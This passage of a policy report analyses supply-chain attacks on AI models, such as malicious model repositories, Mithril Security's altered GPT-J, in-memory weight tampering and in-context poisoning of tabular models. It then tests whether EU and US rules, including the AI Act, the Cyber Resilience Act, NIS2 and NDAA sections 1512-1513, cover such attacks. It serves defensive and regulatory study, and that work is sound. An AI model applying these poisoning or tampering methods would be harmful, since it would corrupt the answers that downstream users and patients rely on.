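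In a May 2026 case, the security company HiddenLayer reported that a malicious Hugging Face repository called open-oss-privacy-filter had run code on the computers of real users who installed it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), working from press coverage of HiddenLayer's findings, links the repository to malicious software on npm and suggests that one coordinated group was behind both, though nobody has confirmed the group's identity. The firm advised companies to isolate any computer with the package installed and replace every credential that computer could reach. Companies would get the same advice after installing a malicious npm package, because the attacker used Hugging Face to deliver malware and did not need a working model.

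Scanning a model file for malicious code would not detect weights altered to change the model's answers, since the weights are only numbers. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of GPT-J, an open-weight model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and otherwise answered much as before. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under an account name one letter away from that of EleutherAI, the original developer. A legal duty to scan model files would therefore help against attacks like the one in May 2026, but scanning would not detect a model like Mithril's.

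### Changing weights through hardware

A running model's weights sit in a computer's memory, where whoever controls the computer might be able to change them. The security firm Eclypsium described this risk in an October 2026 report, which Geller (2026) summarises in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*. The model depends on many layers beneath it, including the operating system, graphics drivers and firmware (the built-in software that controls a machine's components). An attacker who compromises any of them may be able to bias the model. Eclypsium's example is a model that starts to write insecure code in a particular pattern. The firm considers the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, the easiest target.

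Eclypsium was warning about what attackers could do, and Geller's article does not describe an attack on any company. The warning deserves less weight than the TanStack and Hugging Face incidents, and Eclypsium has a commercial interest because it sells firmware and hardware protection. Still, Eclypsium has identified a gap in any rule that relies on hashes alone. If an attacker changes the weights only in memory, the file on disk stays the same and its hash still matches, so the company using the model could check the file every day and find nothing wrong. A company that rents its computers from a cloud provider may have no way to inspect the firmware, and many other customers may be running their models on the same kind of machine.

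## How to test whether a framework covers an upstream attack

A framework covers an upstream attack if it requires someone in the supply chain to do something that would prevent the attack, reveal it or limit the damage. Seven questions help determine whether it does. They were written for this report and have no official standing, though several draw on published work. They work best when applied to one attack at a time, because the same law may cover a stolen signing certificate but miss a poisoned web page.

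### The seven questions

1. Does the framework apply to the organisation that the attacker hit? In an upstream attack this is often a website owner, a volunteer maintainer or a model hub. A law can reasonably leave a pharmacists' association alone, but then it has to give a duty to someone further along, such as the developer who takes in the association's page. If it applies to nobody in the chain, the other questions don't matter.

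2. Does the duty name the asset that the attacker changed, whether data, weights or software? Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a study of international agreements, call the underlying property precision. A precise rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires.

3. Does the duty protect integrity, or only confidentiality? Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, and that integrity has no equivalent. They define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" is useful because it could also reach a corrupt data labeller, whose edits are not unauthorised.

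4. Does the framework bind anyone, and from what date? Abbott and colleagues observe that a non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty, so detailed wording is no evidence of a legal duty. The date needs a separate check, since a law can be in force before all of its duties apply.

5. Must evidence travel to the next party? This could be a hash, a provenance record or an attestation. A record that stays with the company that made it does not help anyone downstream to trace a fault.

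6. Must anyone warn the companies downstream? A duty to notify a regulator counts only if the regulator or the company must then pass the warning on.

7. Can anyone check compliance? Abbott and colleagues use the term delegation for giving third parties the authority to interpret and apply a rule. Authority alone is not enough here. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), regulators lack practical ways to verify that organisations follow AI security standards, and training-data poisoning does not fit existing audit procedures. An inspector therefore needs both the power to look and a defined thing to look for.

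Each answer should cite the clause that supports it, and the answers should not be combined into a single score. Abbott and colleagues argue that obligation, precision and delegation each vary by degree and independently of one another. One of their examples is the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which is binding and quite precise but gives almost no authority to any outside body. An AI law built the same way would do well on the fourth question and badly on the seventh, and a combined score would hide that weakness.

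### What companies can see of their suppliers

The questions about evidence and warnings matter because many companies know little about their supply chain beyond their immediate supplier. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, draws on a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations and a workshop held in September 2025. Of those surveyed, 78% said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and 28% said it had changed vendors because of trust or compliance problems.

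There were 18 respondents, so those percentages represent 14 and five people. Some respondents shared an employer, and there were too few to represent companies in general. But they came from organisations such as Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, which probably know more about their suppliers than the maker of a revision app for nursing students does.

The more useful part for a drafter is a list of "grey zones", where accountability and control are fragmented or unclear. It includes open-source packages, outsourced data labelling, pre-trained models and models that companies use over the internet without holding the weights. It also includes joint projects between organisations, because partners often share data and models without managing the risks together, and unclear accountability then makes it hard to respond to an incident. Plexal and GCSCC call for rules on who is accountable for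 the security of each component, but do not say who that should be.

### A rule that fails

A one-line rule such as "Developers shall secure their models" would do little in the pharmacists' example, in which an attacker changes a dose on a web page.

"Developers" includes the company that trained the base model and may include the three companies that built products on it. It excludes the association and Common Crawl, and probably the research group that built the dataset. It would also exclude TanStack's maintainers, because they do not develop models. The rule still partly passes the first question, because it applies to one company that could check what it takes in.

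But it doesn't clearly require that company to check anything, because the model is the only asset it names. A lawyer could argue that securing a model requires securing its training data, but the developer could reply that the attacker never touched the model.

The meaning of "secure" is just as uncertain. A developer who keeps the weights on an encrypted server and lets only a few employees access them has secured them against theft, but the model would still give the wrong dose.

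The word "shall" would be binding in a statute, but standards bodies also use it in voluntary documents, where a company must comply only if it wants to claim that it meets the standard. The rule also has no start date, so a developer could not tell whether it applies to models already on a hub.

The answer to the last three questions is no. The developer does not have to tell product makers which dataset it used. If it discovers the false dose, it can correct its next model without warning the hospital chatbot's maker. A regulator could demand to see the developer's security measures but would have no standard to judge them by.

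### Why a mention is not coverage

A legislator who had read about poisoning might propose an amendment reading "Developers shall secure their models, including against data poisoning." Anyone searching for laws on data poisoning would find the rule and might list it as covering the problem.

The amendment improves the duty by bringing in training data and making clear that it concerns integrity. It doesn't change the answers to the other five questions, though, and the developer still would not know what to do about a page copied from a respectable site. Counting a mention of the term as coverage is a common and easy mistake because the term is simple to search for.

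*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes documents that mention a risk from those that address it. It covers 684 enacted and proposed US federal documents on AI, which a language model had scored on 24 risks. Security vulnerabilities and attacks appeared in 332 documents, more than any other risk. Only 73 of those, or 22%, reached "good coverage", which required explicit measures with clear procedures, typically at least a paragraph long. The rest had no more than a few sentences on the subject and no specific measures.

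Even the 73 documents may not cover an upstream attack. The category includes other kinds of attack, and a proposed bill counts the same as an enacted law. The check on the scoring was also fairly limited. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that the project team chose the language model for the scoring after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents.

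The count can also understate coverage, because the collection generally excludes laws that aren't specific to AI. A computer-crime statute, for example, could apply to an upstream attack without being counted. Hung and colleagues therefore describe their results as a measure of attention, not of whether regulation is adequate.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post, scores 21 laws, standards and policies from 0 to 3 across eight broad areas of risk. Of the scores, 58% were 0, 30% were 1 (a mention only), 10% were 2 (provisions) and 2% were 3 (provisions backed by enforcement). These are one person's judgements, although the author published the excerpts behind them.

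The averages in the post also show why the test should ask separately whether a framework is legally binding. Anthropic's safety policy scored 2.3 on security and conflict, while the EU AI Act scored 0.5. The policy covers those risks in more detail, but a regulator can fine a company for breaching the Act.

### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers looked for gaps by reading three frameworks line by line: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data-protection regulator, and ALTAI, the EU's assessment list for trustworthy AI. They noted each passage that could weaken security if a company followed it as written, and assigned it a root cause, a likelihood and a severity. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset of the findings, weighted towards the most serious concerns.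 A finding in that subset was kept only if at least three experts accepted it.

The audit reports 136 concerns. The researchers agreed closely, scoring between 0.84 and 0.90 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. Their most relevant finding is that all three frameworks lack detailed guidance on risks from third parties, which are the source of upstream attacks. They also objected to phrases such as "Implement security measures" and "Maintain data integrity" because a company could not tell from them what to do. "Maintain data integrity" would pass the test's question on integrity but give an inspector nothing to check.

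The audit's numerical scores deserve much less weight.

| Framework | Concerns | Risk Severity Index | Attack Vector Potential Index | Compliance-Security Gap | Average Root Cause Vulnerability Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 10.54 | 0.29 | 69.23% | 0.25 |
| UK toolkit | 30 | 10.10 | 0.30 | 80.00% | 0.25 |
| ALTAI | 28 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 75.00% | 0.33 |

The Risk Severity Index summarises likelihood, rated from 1 to 5, and severity, rated from 1 to 4. It depends on the researchers' judgement, and the three results are close together.

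The Compliance-Security Gap gives the UK toolkit a figure of 80%, which it defines as the number of high-risk concerns divided by all the concerns found. Four out of five of the problems the researchers noticed were therefore high-risk. The paper also describes the 80% as the share of high-risk concerns that remain unaddressed, which contradicts its own definition. The figure does not measure what proportion of attacks the toolkit fails to address.

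The figures are also inconsistent. The paper's breakdown by severity puts 19 of the UK toolkit's 30 concerns (63%), 17 of ALTAI's 28 (61%) and 49 of the NIST framework's 78 (63%) in the top two categories. These shares are too close to support the ranking. Elsewhere the paper gives the NIST share as 56.41%.

The Root Cause Vulnerability Score is each root cause's share of the total risk. The shares always add up to 1, so their average depends only on the number of causes. The average is 0.25 for the NIST framework and the UK toolkit, which have four causes each, and 0.33 for ALTAI, which has three. ALTAI's higher average is therefore not evidence of weakness, although the paper treats it as such.

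The Attack Vector Potential Index combines each cause's share of the concerns with its share of the risk, so it rises when the concerns cluster under one cause. In ALTAI, 19 of the 28 concerns came under "under-defined processes". Squaring each of the three causes' shares of the concerns and adding the squares gives 0.51, the same as the published score. The index is therefore not good evidence that a company following ALTAI is more exposed to attack.

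Simple counts can also mislead, because a framework can have fewer concerns just by covering less. The researchers link the NIST framework's 78 concerns to its broader coverage. Their definition of a concern also focused on unauthorised access and the exposure of sensitive data, so a reader using it could easily miss that a framework never requires anyone to check whether data has changed. None of the three documents is primarily a security standard, but the researchers audited them because companies use them as if they were.

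### Starting from a list of attacks

Omissions are easier to find if researchers start with a list of threats and look for each one in the framework. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports scores for 16 frameworks against 193 threats to AI agents. Guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP scored highest, at 65.3%, and the lowest score was 6.2%. These scores depend on how the researchers divide up the threats. If a list has ten entries for malicious prompts and one for poisoned data, a framework can miss the poisoned data and still score well.

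*From Models to Services* (2026) uses verbal ratings instead. It rates OWASP's guidance as partly covering one security goal because the supply-chain entry addresses only malicious artifacts. That explanation is more useful to a drafter than the rating, which doesn't show what is missing.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) compares frameworks without scoring them. The coalition, a project of the standards body OASIS, looked at Google's Secure AI Framework, Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE. It concluded that they concentrate on threats to models already in use and pay too little attention to where a model came from, cryptographic checks of its integrity and pre-trained models from untrusted sources. Someone following these frameworks could therefore miss a model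 like Mithril's edited copy of GPT-J.

The conclusion is plausible, but the Coalition for Secure AI offers little support for it. Its comparison is a few paragraphs long, cites no specific provisions, and has an unfilled placeholder where it should link to further material. A drafter could use the comparison as a list of likely gaps, but would have to read the frameworks clause by clause to confirm them.

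## What European Union law covers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires protection against data poisoning and model poisoning, but only from providers of high-risk AI systems, who are usually far downstream of the attack. This requirement does not apply yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate security duty since August 2025, but it does not mention poisoning, and the official code of practice that details it deals mostly with theft. Two broader cybersecurity laws, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 Directive, cover corrupted software packages better than corrupted datasets.

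### The duty to resist poisoning

Article 15(5), as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures against attacks on the training data, which the Act calls data poisoning, and on "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. These measures must range from prevention and detection to repair. Article 15(5) does well on two questions of the coverage test. It names the assets that an upstream attacker changes, and it protects integrity, because it covers how the system behaves and not only who has seen its files.

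Parts of the wording could still leave some attacks uncovered. A lawyer could argue that a corrupt data labeller is not an "unauthorised third party", but the absence of those words from the sentence on poisoning supports the opposite view. The phrase "used in training" fits a company that fine-tunes a base model containing a backdoor, but not one that only sends requests to the same model over the internet, which involves no training. In the second case, a regulator would have to rely on the general sentence about altered outputs.

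Most AI products fall outside the Article. The listed areas that make a system high-risk include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Regulated products, such as medical devices, count as high-risk only if they need an outside safety assessment. A general chatbot or coding assistant usually belongs to neither group, however many people use it.

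In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

A system that is on the market before its compliance date is exempt from these requirements unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same system. If a provider learns in 2029 that an older product contains a poisoned base model, replacing the model could count as a significant design change and trigger all the high-risk requirements, whereas leaving it in place would not. Other product-safety law may still require a repair, but the AI Act gives the provider a reason to delay it. Systems intended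 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, it must specify by August 2027 where existing safety law can replace parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It may allow a replacement only if the existing law protects health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well. Anyone checking coverage for a medical device or a lift will need to read those decisions and see whether the replacement rules deal with poisoning.

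### The draft standard

Article 15(5) gives no method for deciding whether a provider's measures are appropriate. The European standards committee CEN/CLC/JTC 21 is drafting one in the standard *prEN 18282*. It submitted the draft for comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for 12 January 2027. Providers who follow the finished standard will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but only once the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

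The draft has separate clauses on data poisoning, model poisoning and testing a system's resistance to poisoning. It also requires documentation of threats, measures and tests, which would give inspectors something definite to ask for, which they now lack. The draft defines some terms more broadly than a reader of the Act might expect. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system retrieves or receives while running. Integrity means "accuracy and completeness", so the pharmacists' page would lack integrity simply because the dose is wrong, regardless of who changed it or whether they had permission.

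The draft excludes conventional IT security, so it would not cover stolen npm tokens or exposed signing certificates. It also lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its documentation. Providers are likely to use that option because nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely, and the draft's effect will depend heavily on how critically regulators review the justifications.

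### Data supplied while a system is running

The draft's definition of data poisoning matters because the Act's own categories do not fit some newer systems. Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested two models that predict the answer for one row of a table from other rows whose answers are known. The operator supplies those other rows, called the context, with each request, and the models do not train on them.

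Alparslan copied the row to be predicted, gave the copy the wrong answer and put it in the context. Across 30 public datasets, one copy reversed 53% of one model's previously correct predictions and 65% of the other's. Three copies reversed almost all of them. Accuracy on other rows hardly changed, so a company that monitored only overall performance would not have noticed the attack. Someone who can write to a live table could also delete the false row after the prediction. The attacks were deliberately crude, and a search for exact duplicates found every false row, but it would miss one that was merely similar.

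The AI Act defines training data as data used to fit a model's learnable parameters, and input data as the data from which a system produces an output. Research on robustness makes a similar division, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), tracing unwanted changes in outputs to the model, its input data or its training data. Context rows arrive at prediction time, as input data does, but they also supply the examples from which the model infers its answer, as training data does. Alparslan leaves their legal classification open.

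Classifying context rows as input data may make little difference under Article 15(5), which also covers inputs designed to make a model err. It matters more under Article 10, whose data management rules apply to training, validation and testing data. If context rows are input data, a provider could have to document the origin of every training document but not of the table its system reads each day. The same applies to web pages that a chatbot finds while answering, which is probably how the Pravda network's articles had their effect.

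### The origin of data and the duties of suppliers

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their datasets properly, including "data collection processes and the origin of data". A provider that fine-tunes a base model on hospital records would have to deal with where those records came from. It is less clear whether the provider must also answer for the billions of web pages someone else used to train the base model. The Article covers the datasets on which the high-risk system "shall be developed", which could include those pages, but the provider may be unable to see them.

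Article 25(4) is meant to help with that by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. According to the Official Journal text, the 2026 amendments added AI models to the list and made breaches punishable by fines. A provider could use the agreement to demand hashes, provenance records or quick warning of a backdoor, but the Article doesn't specifically require any of these.

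Datasets are not on the list. A lawyer could call a dataset a component, but Article 10 refers to "data sets" by name, which suggests that the legislators would have named them here if they had meant to include them. Even if a dataset is a component, the duty would probably not apply to a freely licensed one, because third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt.

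General-purpose models do not get this exception. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model therefore needs a written agreement with every provider that builds a high-risk system on it, which will be hard to arrange when anyone can download the weights without contacting the developer. It is unclear whether the exception covers the developer of a narrow open-source model, such as one that only reads X-rays, because the amended duty lists AI models separately from components, but the exception mentions only components.

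Article 25(2) covers cases where a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must cooperate with the new provider and tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", which would presumably include any backdoor the original provider had discovered. But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

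### General-purpose models

In the pharmacists' example, the wrong dose enters a base model before any of the three product makers is involved. Article 53 applies to the developers of all general-purpose models on the EU market. Hogan Lovells' chart *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists duties to prepare technical documentation, give information to downstream companies, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. None of these duties requires developers to secure the model.

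The information that developers must give downstream companies could still help to trace an attack, because it has to cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the developer curated it. However, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide this information unless the model poses a systemic risk. A company that downloads an open-weight model may therefore have less right to know where the training data came from than a customer of a closed model.

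Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms that the July amendments did not defer it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches.

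### What the Code of Practice asks developers to secure

The Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they meet Article 55. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, has ten commitments. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

In Commitment 6, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for their models and infrastructure, so that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. Unauthorised access could include an intruder changing the weights. The other two risks involve weights being leaked or stolen.

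The commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is free to download. It makes much less sense for tampering, because a company might keep an older model in a popular product for years, and an attacker who altered it would reach all its users even if better models were available elsewhere.

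The developer's duty under Commitment 6 also ends when it publishes the weights. Nobody can steal a public file, but once the weights are public, other people can pass off altered copies as the original, as Mithril Security did with GPT-J. Users then need a reliable way to check that they have the right file.

Under the security measures in Appendix 4 of the Code, signatories must keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, encrypt those weights, limit who and what can access them, and set alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

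The appendix mentions training data once, under insider threats. To reduce the risk of sabotage, signatories check "training data for indications of tampering", but the Code does not specify how. The heading matters because a reasonable response to an insider threat could be to record a dataset's hash on arrival and check it again before training. This would show whether an employee had altered the file in between, but it would not detect the pharmacists' wrong dose, which was already in the dataset when it arrived.

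The developers' duties can reasonably be read more broadly. Article 55 is not limited to theft, and cybersecurity ordinarily includes integrity. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, mentions securing datasets as well as weights. A recital cannot create a duty, but courts use recitals to interpret one. Article 55 also lacks the Code's exemption for less capable models, so a developer whose model is exempt from Commitment 6 must still protect it adequately if it poses a systemic risk. Following the Code does not by itself establish compliance, since the recitals to the 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity.

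Other parts of the Code also mention poisoned data. Measure 3.1 lists reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering as one way to gather information about a systemic risk. Measure 5.1 lists filtering and cleaning training data as an example of a safety measure. Neither depends on Commitment 6, so the exemption for less capable models does not affect them. Many of the access controls in Appendix 4 would also stop an intruder from changing weights, although the Code presents them as protection against copying.

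This broader reading is convincing for tampering inside a developer's own systems. If someone broke in and altered the weights of a leading model, the developer would struggle to argue that Article 55 was irrelevant. The reading is weaker for poisoned public data. The data checks in Measures 3.1 and 5.1 are examples, and a signatory can choose other methods. The checks are also meant to control systemic risks, which under the Code must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. An agent with a backdoor that makes it run an attacker's code might pose such a risk, but a model that gives the wrong dose for one rarely prescribed medicine almost certainly would not.

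### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

The Cyber Resilience Act is clearer about components than the AI Act is. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence so that other people's components, including free packages whose maintainers are not in business, do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must fix its own product and tell the component's maintainer. The Act also requires products to protect the integrity of data, programs and settings against changes the user has not authorised.

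Each manufacturer has to draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the software components in its product. The inventory must cover at least the top-level dependencies, meaning the packages the product uses directly. The inventory for a web application built with TanStack would list TanStack but could omit the packages TanStack depends on. Regulators can ask for the inventory, but customers receive it only if the manufacturer decides to share it.

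Volunteers who publish free software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. A foundation or company that provides sustained support for free software intended for commercial use can be an "open-source software steward". Stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with regulators and report some incidents, but regulators cannot fine them. If an open-source project has neither a business nor a steward behind it, only the manufacturers that use it have duties under the Act.

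Models and datasets fit the Act poorly. It defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. A dataset of web pages is not code, so a research group that publishes one would not be a software manufacturer. Weights are numbers, and it is debatable whether a file of them counts as software when distributed alone. A pickle file that runs instructions when opened looks more like software than a file holding only weights. A model inside a phone app is part of a product the Act covers, but the minimum inventory need not mention the data that trained it. Chatbots available only through a website may also be outside the Act, since the Act covers remote services only where a product needs them to function.

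Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. A new Article 42(3) of the AI Act repeats this rule. The rule could have allowed ordinary software security to substitute for protection against poisoning. The main safeguard is that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Regulators should therefore check that the declaration addresses protection against poisoning, and one that covers only passwords and software updates should not be enough. Medical devices cannot use this route because they have their own EU law and the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to them.

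### Suppliers under NIS2

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products, while the NIS2 Directive deals with the security of organisations' own networks, including employees' computers like those from which the TanStack worm stole credentials. EU countries implement the directive through national law. The directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including hospitals and cloud providers. They must manage cybersecurity risks, including those from their direct suppliers and service providers, and must consider how securely each of these develops its products.

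NIS2's supply-chain duty refers to "direct" suppliers, which limits what it can do about an upstream attack. A hospital would have to consider the security of the company that sells it a chatbot. It would have no express duty to look into the base model's developer, the dataset or the original web page, although it could ask its supplier about them. The Commission proposed changes to NIS2 in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case reported on the AI Act amendments in July 2026.

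### The seven questions applied

The table applies the coverage test to the three duties that come closest to covering an upstream attack.

| Question | AI Act, Article 15(5) | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to the organisation attacked? | Only if it provides a high-risk system | Only if it develops a model with systemic risk | If it sells hardware or software; lighter duties for open-source stewards |
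| Does it name the asset? | Training data and pre-trained components | The model and its infrastructure; training data in Appendix 4.4 | Software and hardware; not training data |
| Does it protect integrity? | Yes | Arguably in Article 55; the Code concentrates on theft | Yes, in Annex I |
| Is it binding, and from when? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Article 55 since August 2025; the Code is voluntary | Yes, mostly from December 2027 |
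| Must evidence travel downstream? | Not under Article 15; Article 25(4) requires a supplier agreement | Not under Article 55; Article 53 requires some information on data | No, the manufacturer may keep the inventory from customers |
| Must anyone warn companies downstream? | Not under Article 15 | Reports go to regulators | Users, after certain incidents |
| Can anyone check? | Regulators can, but the standard is a draft | The AI Office can request documents and impose fines | Regulators can request the inventory |

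Supervision is divided between EU and national regulators, which could complicate an investigation into a poisoned base model. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most AI systems that the same company or group builds on its own model. If a separate company built the product, a national authority usually supervises it. One regulator could therefore have access to the model developer's records while several others deal with the products in which the damage appeared.

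### One poisoned dataset

Suppose a research group publishes its dataset with the pharmacists' altered page in it. The rest of the example happens in the EU after August 2028, when all these duties apply.

The pharmacists' association has no duty under the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act, because it supplies neither an AI system or model nor a software product. It is also unlikely to be in a sector that NIS2 covers. This is sensible for a small organisation with a website, provided that someone downstream has to check what it publishes.

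Common Crawl does not have to, because it copies web pages and does not develop a model. The research group is in much the same position, since a public dataset is not an AI model or, on any natural reading, software. If the group trains a small model to test its data, the Act does not cover that model as long as the group uses it only for research and does not place it on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains.

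The duties of the base model's developer depend on whether the model is above the systemic-risk threshold. Below it, the developer must publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy, but has no general duty to look for poisoned data. If it releases the weights under an open-source licence, it does not have to routinely give product makers information about provenance. Above the threshold, the developer must secure the model adequately and, if it has signed the Code and is not exempt, check the training data for tampering. A poisoned page would show no sign of tampering if it was fluently written, came from a respectable site and was in a dataset whose hash matched.

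The model hub probably has no legal duty specific to this attack. The AI Act defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI system available, and a file of weights is a model rather than a complete system. NIS2 might apply to a large hub as a cloud provider, but the hub's duty would be to secure its own services, which worked as they should.

The nursing students' revision app is unlikely to be high-risk unless it is used for something like marking or admissions. The pharmacy assistant may not be high-risk either, if it only gives general information. Both companies must comply with the Cyber Resilience Act if they sell software it covers, but rules about insecure components don't obviously apply to a false sentence learned by a model.

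Article 15(5) requires the company that makes the chatbot for hospital doctors to take appropriate measures against data poisoning if the chatbot counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The requirement does not apply if the chatbot was on the market before August 2028 and has not changed since. The hospital may have its own duty under NIS2 to assess the company as a direct supplier, and a patient who received the wrong dose might have a product-liability claim.

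The chatbot's maker is three organisations away from the dataset's source and sees only the finished weights. It can demand information from the base model's developer through the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. It has no such right against the association, Common Crawl or the research group, and none of them owes it a security duty under these laws. The research group holds the record that would lead to the altered page.

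## What United States law and federal procurement cover

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to protect training data or models from tampering. Its binding rules apply to companies that sell AI to the federal government and to the few developers large enough to fall under new laws in California and New York. Congress has told the Pentagon to address data poisoning and to make its contractors do the same, but it is unclear how much of this the Pentagon has done.

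### Sections 1512 and 1513

Since late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Two sections of the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, deal directly with attacks on AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide AI security policy. The policy must address "model tampering", "supply chain attacks" and model serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file, as in the pickle cases. It must also set testing and auditing standards so that systems resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation".

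The term "data poisoning" appears in section 1513, not in section 1512, where the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it. The mistake matters because section 1512 binds only the Pentagon, while section 1513 leads to duties for its suppliers.

Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must cover supply-chain risks, "including counterfeit parts or data poisoning risks", and "adversarial tampering with artificial intelligence systems". It lists theft separately, so a contractor could not plausibly argue that it covers only confidentiality. The covered technology includes source code, weights and the data used in development. Section 1513 therefore identifies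 the assets more clearly than any EU duty that already applies.

Contractors have no duty under section 1513 until the Pentagon takes several more steps. The Secretary must write the framework and then either amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (the Pentagon's contracting rules) or "take other similar action". Contracting officers can then add the new terms to contracts. To check compliance, the Pentagon is supposed to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme in which defence contractors assess their own security or have an outside assessor do it.

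The new terms would bind companies that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host its AI. A company that only publishes an open-weight model has no such agreement, even if a contractor builds on its model. The department could still hold the contractor responsible for that model, because the covered technology includes "all associated components". The Secretary must also tailor the requirements to each contractor's task, weigh them against the cost of slowing AI development and give priority to the most capable systems. A small model that sorts maintenance records might therefore get light requirements, although the poisoning experiments give no reason to think small models are safer.

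CMMC is an awkward base for rules on poisoning. The Pentagon designed it to check how contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information, so it focuses on who can access a file. A contractor could do well in a CMMC assessment while keeping a poisoned dataset on a secure server. The new framework would have to add requirements on where data came from and how the contractor tested the model.

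### What the Pentagon has done since

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that it required only a progress update to Congress by 16 June 2026. The policy under section 1512 was due the same day, and a report on the Pentagon's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Three weeks before that deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* said the report had not yet been delivered.

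It is unclear whether the Pentagon met these deadlines. Neither section requires it to publish the documents, so it could have finished a policy without making it public. The Pentagon has released other guidance on AI. Its rules on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*), but nothing identifies them as the policy that section 1512 requires. An October memo on buying AI supports President Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

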